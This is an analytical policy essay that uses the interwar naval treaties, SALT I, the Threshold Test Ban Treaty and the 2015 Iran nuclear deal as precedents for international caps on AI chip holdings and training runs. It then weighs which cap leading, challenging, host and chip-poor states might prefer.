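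The Washington Naval Treaty limited Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships but let it keep 580,450 tons, which would fall to 558,950 after two new ships replaced four old ones. The limit applied to replacements, so the fleet would shrink to the agreed size as old ships retired. A cap on chip holdings could work the same way. A state above its cap would keep its existing chips but could replace only some of them. Its stock would fall faster than Britain's fleet did, because few chips stay in use for twenty years, the service life the treaty set for a battleship.

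According to Hall, navies followed the battleship total closely because negotiators had set it well below what the navies already owned. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in replacing battleships until the end of 1936.

### The race to build 10,000-ton cruisers

The American delegation had wanted totals for smaller warships too. Britain asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers to protect its empire's trade routes and offered the United States only 300,000. The negotiators gave up on a total and limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

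Navies then began to build cruisers of exactly that size. According to Hall, designers aimed to build the most powerful ship that would escape the battleship rules. The limits determined the design so completely that people called the result the "Washington" cruiser. The halt in battleship building encouraged the switch to cruisers. The historian Roger Dingman writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that in 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended 10,000-ton cruisers as one way to make up for what the treaty had taken away.

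In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to agree on a cruiser total, but the conference failed. The United States wanted to extend the battleship ratio of 5:5:3 to cruisers and keep the right to build large ones. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, many of them smaller, totaling about 560,000 tons. A limit on total tonnage could not settle this, because the two countries disagreed about how to divide the tonnage as well as how much to allow. Dingman adds that each delegation misjudged the others and that no president or prime minister had staked his reputation on success.

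Before the talks began, Time magazine had also pointed out that a treaty to limit cruisers could lead the United States to build more of them. Britain already had 14 of the large cruisers and the United States had two, both unfinished. If the parties agreed on equal totals, Britain was unlikely to scrap a dozen new ships, so the United States would have to build up to the limit at a cost of at least $140 million.

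American officials next looked for a "yardstick", a formula for comparing cruisers of different kinds. They never produced one, and American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* argues that the search for a mathematical answer distracted them from the political dispute. H100-equivalents and TPP are better yardsticks for chips than anyone had for cruisers, because engineers can measure a chip's speed. But negotiators would still have to agree on how much computing each country should have.

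The London treaty finally set cruiser totals in 1930. It separated heavy cruisers, with 8-inch guns, from light ones, with guns of about 6 inches. The tonnages below are from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, and the 1927 numbers are from *Time*.

| Country | Heavy cruisers, 1927 | Heavy cruisers allowed, 1930 | Heavy tonnage allowed | Light tonnage allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
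| Britain | 14 | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 4 | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The United States got more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones, so each could tell its public that the two navies were equal. But together the three countries could own 45 heavy cruisers, more than twice as many as they had owned or been building three years earlier. France and Italy, which could not agree on a ratio between their own fleets, stayed outside the cruiser limits.

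Hall still thinks the 1930 totals were partly successful. Britain and the United States had been close to a race that would have taken their cruiser fleets well above the new limits, but the fleets hardly changed in size for about four years afterwards.

From 1922 to 1930, treaty limits applied to the size of each cruiser but not to the total, which is the closest historical parallel to capping cluster size without capping total chip holdings. Each navy built more cruisers of the largest legal size, and by the time the parties agreed on a total, it had to be high enough to fit the ships they had built or insisted on building. The lack of a limit on the total was not the only cause. Navies might have moved money from battleships to cruisers anyway, because cruisers were cheaper and because submarines and aircraft had made many officers doubt the value of battleships.

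Exemptions for small ships had a similar effect. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to be smaller than that and not count toward its carrier total. The 1930 treaty closed that loophole but exempted warships under 600 tons, and Italy, Japan and France then designed torpedo boats to qualify for the exemption. A monitoring threshold of sixteen H100s would similarly give developers a reason to build clusters of fifteen to avoid monitoring.

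### Japan's objection to its ratio

Japan's battleship total was 60% of America's. Its naval planners expected to fight an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and they believed they needed 70% to win. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would lose an unrestricted naval arms race. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

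Japan benefited militarily from this. Hall argues that neither Western navy could challenge Japan in the waters off China without nearby bases. He also points out that Japan built up to its limits while the United States stayed below its own, so Japan had more cruisers under the 1930 treaty. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, favoured staying in the system because American industry could outbuild Japan's by far more than five to three.

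Many other officers saw the ratio as an insult. In 1930 Japanese negotiators won 69.75% for all smaller warships combined, but little more than 60% for heavy cruisers, which mattered most to the admirals. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of the wound. According to Dingman, the treaty's opponents then gradually drove its supporters out of influential navy posts.

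In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. When the powers met again in London a year later, it demanded a "common upper limit", the same total for the three largest navies. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936) told the US Senate that the American delegation, which he led, had refused because the United States and Britain had more to defend, so equal fleets would have made Japan the stronger power in practice. Japan left the conference on January 15, 1936, expressing regret that its proposal "cannot secure general support", according to a chronology at ibiblio.

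Equal totals would have ignored differences in what each navy had to protect, but unequal totals ranked Japan third in a public document. Dingman concludes that years of bargaining had turned fleet sizes into measures of status as well as safety. A cap on chip holdings that gave each country a different allowance would create a similar public ranking.

### Why the 1936 treaty dropped totals

The remaining countries had to give up or sign a weaker treaty. Davis told the Senate that every power except Britain and the United States had refused to renew the totals and ratios. Limits on single ships were easier to agree on because they were the same for everyone, so no government had to accept a lower number than its rival.

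The Second London Naval Treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. It lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches, unless one of the Washington powers refused, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. It also lowered the limit on carriers from 27,000 to 23,000 tons. To end the competition in large cruisers, the parties agreed not to build any ship between 8,000 and 17,000 tons. They also promised to share their building plans every year and the design of each new ship.

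Only the United States, France and Britain, with most of its dominions, signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. A signatory could exceed the limits if a non-signatory did so or if its own security required it, and Hall writes that these clauses seemed to leave loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through". Britain later brought in Germany and the Soviet Union through separate agreements, but the Soviet government insisted on 16-inch guns and an exemption for its Pacific fleet. Japan refused to join, placing more value on keeping its own plans secret than on learning about other countries' ships.

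In May 1936 Japan denied rumours that it was designing a giant battleship, but it later built two of about 66,000 tons, nearly twice the limit. By 1938 Britain and the United States had used the escape clause to raise their maximum to 45,000 tons. Hall concludes that the agreements of the mid-1930s had no effect on what their signatories built. The treaty lasted less than three years, although Davis had hoped that its flexibility would make it last longer than the rigid ones before it.

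Limits on single items are not necessarily useless. In 1936 most of the governments concerned wanted to rearm, and Hall doubts that they would have signed any treaty that prevented it. The treaty does show that governments may agree to a single-item limit because it demands little of them. MIRI's cap on training runs would demand more, since it is lower than the computation used for some existing models.

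In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed that the German fleet could grow to a total of 35% of the British one. The agreement did not hold Germany back, but Hall finds that it had the unexpected benefit of giving Britain a figure to plan for. Hall thinks that without it Britain might have built battleships with money it needed for aircraft. A cap on chip holdings could be useful in the same way even if it were too high to stop anyone from building, provided that rivals believed the number.

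### Overweight ships and no inspectors

None of these treaties provided for inspections. Under the Washington treaty, a government only had to report the names of the battleships and carriers it was replacing, the displacement and main dimensions of the new ships, and the dates when work on them was authorised, started and finished. The other parties had to trust these reports or check them through spies, naval attachés and the press.

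Hall thinks this caused little difficulty at first because warships are large and slow to build, and nobody can easily hide one or convert a merchant ship into one. Their weight was much harder to check than their number, and most of the cheating involved weight:

| Ships | Limit in tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's *Nachi* and *Atago* cruiser classes | 10,000 | About 13,000 | 30% |
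| Italy's *Zara* cruiser class | 10,000 | More than 11,000 | Over 10% |
| Italy's *Littorio* battleship class | 35,000 | About 41,000 | 17% |
| The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 | About 36,000 | 9% |

Japan and Italy declared false weights. The United States instead relied on a clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines when they rebuilt an existing ship, although it was converting its carriers from unfinished battlecruisers. British designers stayed within the rules by using reserve boiler water, which did not count towards displacement, to fill the layers that protected their new battleships from torpedoes.

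Cheating on the size of single ships also undermined the limits on total tonnage. If each of the four *Nachi*-class and four *Atago*-class ships was 3,000 tons overweight, Japan had 24,000 undeclared tons, or 22% of the heavy cruiser tonnage it was allowed in 1930. Counting its cruisers would not have revealed the excess, because the number of ships was correct.

Under a chip treaty, inspectors could count the chips in a rack, but they would have to rely largely on the owner's figures for the size of a training run, as the naval powers did for the weight of a ship. A cap on chip holdings is less exposed to falsified figures because inspectors can test a sample of chips to confirm their speed, whereas nobody could weigh a cruiser directly.

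The naval treaties ended because Japan withdrew openly, with the required notice, and not because of the cheating. France also openly exceeded its allowance for new battleships in 1935, after Britain made its agreement with Germany. Inspectors could not have persuaded Japan to stay, even if they had exposed the overweight cruisers.

### Where warships differ from chips

A navy that scrapped a battleship lost the ship's capabilities, so a limit on ships could directly reduce military power. A company that scraps a cluster keeps the models it trained there and can copy them to other chips within hours, so a limit on chips can only reduce how many copies of a model can run at once and how quickly new models appear.

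Warships also had no civilian use. The Washington treaty prohibited navies from preparing merchant ships for heavy guns in peacetime, which was enough to keep merchant ships distinct from warships. No similar rule could separate military from civilian chips, because the same H100 can run a chatbot or guide a cyberattack.

The economic incentives for battleships and AI chips are also nearly opposite. Battleships cost governments a great deal and earned nothing, so finance ministers supported the limits. Dingman notes that this support faded in the 1930s, when governments began to see spending on warships as a way to revive their economies. AI chips already have an economic appeal, because companies buy them expecting a profit.

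Hall writes that a battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one finished fifteen years earlier. He partly credits the treaties, which limited the size of ships and reduced the money for developing new ships. But progress continued in areas the treaties did not cover, such as aircraft, radar and anti-submarine methods. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology. At the estimated rates of algorithmic progress in AI, a fixed number of chips would become thousands of times more productive in eight years.

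### SALT I: counting launchers but not warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements, known as SALT I. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which were underground silos and submarine tubes, for five years. The negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count silos and watch submarines under construction, so neither country had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A chip treaty could include a similar promise for large data centres.

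Satellites could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement did not limit them. Both countries were developing missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. The United States put its new Minuteman III, with three warheads, into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles:

> 550 launchers × 1 warhead = 550
>
> 550 launchers × 3 warheads = 1,650

The United States fitted 31 submarines, with 16 tubes each, for the Poseidon missile, which typically carried about ten warheads. Those 496 tubes could launch nearly 5,000 warheads without exceeding the SALT I freeze on missile launchers.

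Launchers correspond to chips, and warheads to what each chip can accomplish. A cap on chip holdings could fail in the same way if better algorithms let each chip run more copies of a model or train a more capable one. The problem would be worse for chips because a developer can install a better algorithm on a million of them without doing anything a satellite could see. Missiles with several warheads needed test flights, which the other side could observe. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never in effect, used those tests to decide which missiles to count as carrying several warheads.

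### The Threshold Test Ban: measuring a single event

The closest nuclear parallel to a run cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any nuclear weapon with an explosive force of more than 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT). They could hold as many smaller tests as they liked, just as a run cap would allow any number of smaller training runs.

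Each country could detect the other's large tests from thousands of kilometres away by the shock waves they sent through the ground. Estimating their size was harder. A tenfold increase in explosive force raises the seismic magnitude by only about 0.8, and the hard rock at the main Soviet test site made explosions register roughly 0.3 to 0.4 higher than equally large ones in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada scale would therefore have overestimated a Soviet test by a factor of two or three:

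> 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2.4
>
> 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 3.2

In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union was probably exceeding the limit, while many seismologists thought the tests were legal. Both governments said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, using a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable at a speed that showed the size of the explosion. A new protocol gave both sides the right to take such measurements, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after the signing, when the Soviet Union had already held its last nuclear test.

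The negotiators also had to decide what counted as one explosion. A companion treaty of 1976 covered peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, where engineers might set off several charges almost at once. It allowed a group of charges to total 1,500 kilotons if observers could confirm that no single charge exceeded 150 kilotons. A cap on individual training runs needs similar rules for training that a developer splits into parts.

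Training runs would be harder to measure than explosions in most ways. They produce no signal that other countries can detect from a distance, and a developer can pause a run, move it or add to it later. However, inspectors could recompute part of a run afterwards, which is impossible with an explosion. The 1974 treaty still suggests that a run cap should state from the start how inspectors will measure compliance and how large an error the parties will accept. The two governments did have an understanding that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

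### The Iran deal: three limits together

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany that combined several limits. The limits were meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon, so that other countries would have time to react.

Uranium has to be enriched, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to about 90% for a weapon. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas. The time needed is roughly:

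> time = enrichment work still to be done ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge each year)

Starting from natural uranium, a bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year. The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, down from about 19,000 installed:

> 5,000 ÷ (19,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.3 years, or 3.5 months
>
> 5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years, or 13 months

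A limit on centrifuges alone would not have been enough, because about two-thirds of the work of making bomb-grade uranium is already done once it is enriched to the level used in power stations. The deal therefore also limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium gas, which contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs. American officials estimated that the limits together lengthened the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

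The centrifuge limit corresponds to a holdings cap, and the enrichment limit to a run cap. The stockpile corresponds to models that a state has already trained, which it could develop further if it decided to break the agreement. The same reasoning can show how much warning a combination of AI limits would give:

| H100s a state may hold | Time to complete a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP at 40% of peak |
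|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 year |
| 500,000 | 2 months |
| 10 million | 3 days |

Negotiators would have to limit a state to about 80,000 H100s to get the year of warning that the Iran deal aimed for. OpenAI alone used about twenty times as many at the end of 2025. Iran could give up most of its centrifuges without closing hospitals or shutting down online services, but no state with a large AI industry could cut its chips to that level with so little disruption.

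Iran also shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A state that sent its models abroad could keep copies, so a stockpile limit would not work for model weights. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants and monitored centrifuge factories and uranium mines. The inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the main limits when the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the following year.

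## Which limit would different states prefer?

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, only Iran had to give up equipment. A treaty that capped AI chips would require the most from the United States, which has far more of them than any other country. The size of its lead depends on whether negotiators count chips by location or by owner.

### How the world's AI chips are divided

The latest count by location, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dates from October 2026. It uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

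| What the estimate covers | Counted by | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power since 2022 | Location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Large clusters, May 2025 | Location | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Chips at the end of 2025 | Owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most 24% |

The American figure in the last row covers only the five largest owners. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Including them, at Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise it to about 9%. The Chinese share is also higher, at about 11%, when the world's AI hardware is measured in watts, because Chinese companies' chips do less work with the same power.

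Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Europe 2031 scenario, whose forecast builds on AI 2027. The Gulf has much less for now. The United States has approved 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Together, these chips would equal at least 140,000 H100s, or about 0.3% of today's world stock if it has grown to the equivalent of 52 million H100s. The two countries have announced sites totalling 8.5 gigawatts, which would be about 2% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts worldwide in 2031.

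Neither way of counting shows who can use the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented computing under the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. Its "China" category means companies based in the country, not the government. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar mismatches across the industry. Swiss companies have nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location proves that a government has control.

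A treaty that caps each country's chips would have to settle whether they count by owner or by location. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) mentions a 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk announced in Saudi Arabia with Humain. If his company owned the chips, they would count as American under an ownership rule and Saudi under a location rule. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. That is about a third of China's total stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, as implied by Epoch AI's figures. A cap would need rules for chips in storage and for whether Hong Kong's chips count towards China's total.

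### One number for everyone, or one for each state

A cap on individual training runs can be the same for every state. Limits on single warships were easier to accept in 1936 for the same reason. In practice, the cap would restrict very few states at first. The United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg (last updated in August 2026) based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

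A holdings cap needs a rule for dividing the chips. Suppose three states have 10 million H100s between them and agree not to exceed that total. These figures are invented:

| State | H100s now | Share of economy | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 million | 50% | 10% |
| B | 1.5 million | 35% | 40% |
| C | 0.5 million | 15% | 50% |

They could divide the 10 million in several ways (the allowances are in millions):

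| Rule | A | B | C | Largest gain in allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | None, so A keeps its lead |
| Ratio of 6:3:1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | B, by 1.5 million |
| Share of economy | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | B, by 2 million |
| Equal ceilings | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | C, by 2.8 million |
| Share of population | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | C, by 4.5 million |

State A would lose 7 million chips under the population rule and none under a freeze, so the choice of rule would matter more to it than the total.

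Equal ceilings would also allow B and C to have more chips without providing any. On the first day, A would have to remove 4.7 million chips from use, but B and C would still have 1.5 million and 0.5 million. To use their full allowances, they would have to make more chips or find a willing seller. If A controlled the supply, it could refuse to export chips without violating the treaty.

A run cap narrows the gap between states in the quality of their models, but not in how many copies they can run. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, all three states would keep their chips and could train models of the same maximum size. If each used all its chips at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, A would finish such a run in about nine hours, B in two days and C in six. With the model used earlier to estimate how many copies a chip can run, A could then run 80 million copies and C only 5 million.

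If every state had the same ceiling and each of the EU's 27 members counted as a state, the bloc could hold 27 times as much computing power as the United States or China. China would probably object, since American companies could also spread their chips among allied countries. Ceilings proportional to GDP would also favour Europe. Europe 2031 notes that Europe has roughly a quarter of the world's GDP. Its allowance would therefore be about five times its present share of computing power.

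A freeze would turn today's inequality into a legal ratio, though it looks neutral because it requires nobody to give up anything. Between the United States and China, the ratio would be about 7 to 1 if chips are counted by location and at least 13 to 1 if they are counted by owner. Japan's admirals resented the smaller gap of 5 to 3 between American and Japanese capital ships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

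The states would also argue about when the freeze should start. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten use give 20.2 million. The two figures may be from different months. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, delaying the freeze by six months would raise the total by 58%, and each state would want the freeze to start just after its next delivery of chips.

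### How four kinds of state might rank the options

The next table ranks a run cap, a freeze on holdings and an equal ceiling on holdings. It assumes a run cap of about 10^26 FLOP and an equal ceiling below the leader's current stock but above everyone else's. The rankings are inferred from each state's interests, because no government quoted in this section has stated a preference between the caps.

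| State | First | Second | Third | What could reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Run cap | Freeze | Equal ceiling | Fearing the loss of its lead more than the loss of growth |
| Challenger that builds its own chips | Equal ceiling | Run cap | Freeze | Expecting to fall further behind |
| Host of imported chips | Equal ceiling, by location | Run cap | Freeze | Counting chips by owner |
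| Chip-poor state | Run cap | Equal ceiling | Freeze | Guaranteed access to models or chips |

**The leader** could keep expanding its data centres under a run cap, and its companies could earn money by serving existing models to more customers. It could still run several times as many copies as anyone else. But it would give up the advantage of training larger models, and rivals could catch up with its best models. A freeze protects the lead in hardware and lets inspectors work without seeing model weights or algorithms. A leader that worried more about its rival than about its technology companies would choose the freeze.

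Public opinion could push the United States the same way. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In another poll, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. The electricity grid may also slow construction, since the International Energy Agency expects about a fifth of planned data-centre projects worldwide could face delays. If the United States can't build as fast as its companies want, it would give up less by accepting a limit on growth.

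**A challenger** such as China would gain most from equal ceilings on chips, because the leader would have to cut its stock while the challenger could keep building. The leader would be unlikely to agree. One of the other two options, a cap on individual training runs, would let the challenger train models as large as anyone's without shrinking its chip industry. But the challenger would have to accept inspections of its computing, which a secretive government might consider worse than having fewer chips.

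Whether the challenger would want a freeze depends on what it expects to happen without one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. On that forecast, a freeze now would stop the gap from widening. Europe 2031 instead forecasts that China's share, measured in watts, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. A government that believed this would rather wait. Any forecast that made the challenger want a freeze now would make the leader want to delay it, and vice versa.

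**A host** such as the Emirates or Saudi Arabia earns money from the chips on its territory, whoever owns them. If every country had the same ceiling on the chips within its borders, American companies would look for countries still below theirs once the United States reached its own. AGSI reports that both Gulf states already hope to attract computing that American companies can't easily build at home. If the chips counted against their American owners instead, moving them abroad wouldn't get around the limit, and the host would prefer a run cap because it leaves inference unrestricted.

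A freeze would be the worst result for a host with large plans. According to Hancock, Humain said in 2025 that it meant to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as the United States approved the same day. Its next programme, announced in October 2026, covers about 27,000 chips. The best argument for a freeze, or any firm national allowance, is that it could replace yearly requests to Washington with a treaty right. That would help only if suppliers had to fill the allowance.

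**A chip-poor state** has little to lose from either cap today, but a shortage of computing could hurt it. A holdings cap would make computing scarce, and chip owners might serve domestic customers first. A run cap could make computing more available if companies moved chips from research to inference, although the state would wait longer for better models. An equal ceiling would appeal for a different reason, since only it would reduce the leader's advantage in the number of AI copies it can run.

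Guaranteed access to models at a fair price would remove the main objection to a holdings cap and could make the equal ceiling a state's first choice, but the guarantee would have to hold during political disputes. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to restrict AI access for a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's computing. By that logic, a government should want chips on its own soil as well as a contract, and it would accept a low ceiling only if no one else could cut off its service.

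Three of the four states would rank a freeze last, and none would rank the run cap last. The run cap is therefore easier to agree on, even though it requires more intrusive inspections. This would change if the cap were very low. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, no state could get new models at the level of some open models from 2025, and companies in the leading state would lose much more.

### What governments have said

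The American president, Donald Trump, has so far preferred no limit. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he rejected the AI industry's call for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that America must stay ahead of China. A freeze would address this concern about relative position better than a run cap would, but it would conflict with his administration's wish to expand AI at home and sell it abroad. A Commerce Department programme, opened to industry proposals in 2026, promotes exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications.

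That same weekend, Xi Jinping used the BRICS summit in New Delhi to propose a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. An equal ceiling fits that position better than a freeze. A strict cap on training runs would be awkward for China because it would limit the new open models the network could offer. The network could also give chip-poor states another source of models, so they would need American guarantees less.

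China has also turned down chips it could have had. According to Crawford, Beijing had let in some H200s, with several big internet companies obtaining roughly 10,000 each, but had not approved large-scale imports. One explanation is that the government puts building its own chip industry ahead of how many chips China has this year. If so, it would have a strong reason to refuse a freeze, which would fix China's holdings while it was deliberately buying less.

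Chinese scholars have criticised one-way inspections. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines the leaked draft of an American rule, later withdrawn, that would have set conditions by the size of each purchase. Buyers of more than 1,000 GB300s would have had to disclose their business model and customers. For purchases above 200,000, the buyer would have had to invest in American AI and its government would have had to give security assurances. The article argues that American visits to foreign data centres would challenge the host's sovereignty and make the sites resemble American enclaves. A treaty that also let Chinese inspectors visit American data centres would address the one-sidedness but not the sovereignty complaint. Two academics wrote the article, and it doesn't establish the Chinese government's position.

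Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. None of these reported commitments limits chips or training runs. A rule about human control is easier to accept partly because it doesn't put one country ahead of the other.

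Middle powers have asked for oversight more than for limits. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, together with ten companies. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Such a framework could include a cap on chips and cluster size, a cap on training runs, or neither.

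Gulf governments have shown their preferences mainly by what they buy. They have accepted American conditions in return for chips, and in July 2026 the United States eased its restrictions for approved organisations in the Emirates. Hancock writes that Gulf governments' immediate worry is that the turmoil at Nvidia could make American officials slower to approve more exports. A government that depends on those approvals would find it hard to support a cap the United States opposed.

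### The argument for keeping a lead in chips

Some American supporters of safety measures think the unequal distribution of chips is useful. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that democracies should extend their lead in computing power by tightening export controls. It says a large lead would keep authoritarian governments from setting the rules for AI, relieve companies of the pressure to release models before testing them, and make talks with China on safety more likely to succeed. Anthropic thinks quick action could secure a 12-to-24-month lead in capabilities. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls were tightened.

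The paper doesn't discuss a treaty cap, but its reasoning counts against most of the options. An equal ceiling would remove the lead. A cap on training runs would remove much of the lead in models, because Anthropic attributes most past progress to more computation and says Chinese laboratories are already not far behind. A freeze would preserve a lead, but it might come too early for Anthropic's purpose. If the ratio is now about 7 to 1 and tighter controls would make it 11 to 1, the leader gains by waiting. The two ratios come from different methods, so the comparison is rough.

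Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it wants, since they would hold back its competitors. Its argument still has force if the United States would use a lead to slow down. A country can pause for a year and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than a year. IFP recommends extending the American lead for a similar reason, to gain time and leverage. It also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

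Export controls can allow more time to reach an agreement, but they can also make its terms harder to accept and its chip counts harder to check. The larger the American lead, the more a freeze would require China to accept permanent inferiority, and the less the United States would gain from a run cap in return for the models it gave up. Fudan University predicts that American gatekeeping will split AI development into two camps, one of which would build its own supply chain. Suppliers outside China would then have few sales to that camp to report, and inspectors would lose their best source of information about its new chips.

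### Would a combined deal be easier to accept?

Negotiators could apply the same cap on training runs to every state, require every state to declare its hardware, and limit the amount of hardware only for the largest holders. The closest proposal to this is Wenger's limit on new American and Chinese data centres. Wenger argues in Continuations that both powers would gain from the delay, because China could build up demand at home and depend less on exports, while the United States could repair its energy policy.

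In the three-state example, suppose the deal contained a run cap of 10^26 FLOP and a ceiling of 8 million H100s. Only A would be at the ceiling. State B could grow more than fivefold and C sixteenfold before reaching it. Both would do much better under this deal than under a freeze. They would give up nothing by adding the ceiling to a run cap, and the ceiling would stop A's advantage in copies from growing.

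The ceiling would also add little to the inspectors' work, because the run cap already requires an accurate chip count. Small states might object to declaring every site to enforce a limit they were far below. An exemption for small clusters would help them, but it would make hidden training harder to find.

The main obstacle is State A, whose stock would stop growing while B's caught up. If B's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the ceiling in under two years; at 50% a year, it would take a little over four. A government that had rejected a slowdown in order to stay ahead would see this as the worst part of the deal. Without A's consent, the deal would limit almost nobody.

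The parties could tie A's ceiling to B's holdings instead. If A could hold at most five times as many chips as B, it would have to cut its holdings to 7.5 million immediately, and could then add five chips for every one that B added. This would protect A's lead and might discourage B from building, but it might also lead both to add more chips, and it would write A's superiority into the treaty. Alternatively, the parties could let the ceiling rise by a fixed percentage each year, so that A accepts slower growth and B catches up later.

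The ceiling would need to count chips by owner as well as by location. Otherwise A's companies could fill data centres in C, as American companies might do in the Gulf. Counting each chip against both states would prevent this, but it would remove much of the host's reason to join. One compromise would be a separate allowance for foreign-owned chips in host countries, provided the chips were open to inspection and used only for inference.

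States could first agree to cap training runs and declare their hardware, leaving a hardware ceiling for later talks. China would then have to trust the United States to negotiate seriously after getting the run cap it preferred, and American companies would have a strong reason to buy chips before the ceiling took effect, much as navies built cruisers in the 1920s. A temporary ceiling that lapsed unless the parties renewed it would reduce that risk, and the United States might find it easier to sign than a permanent one.
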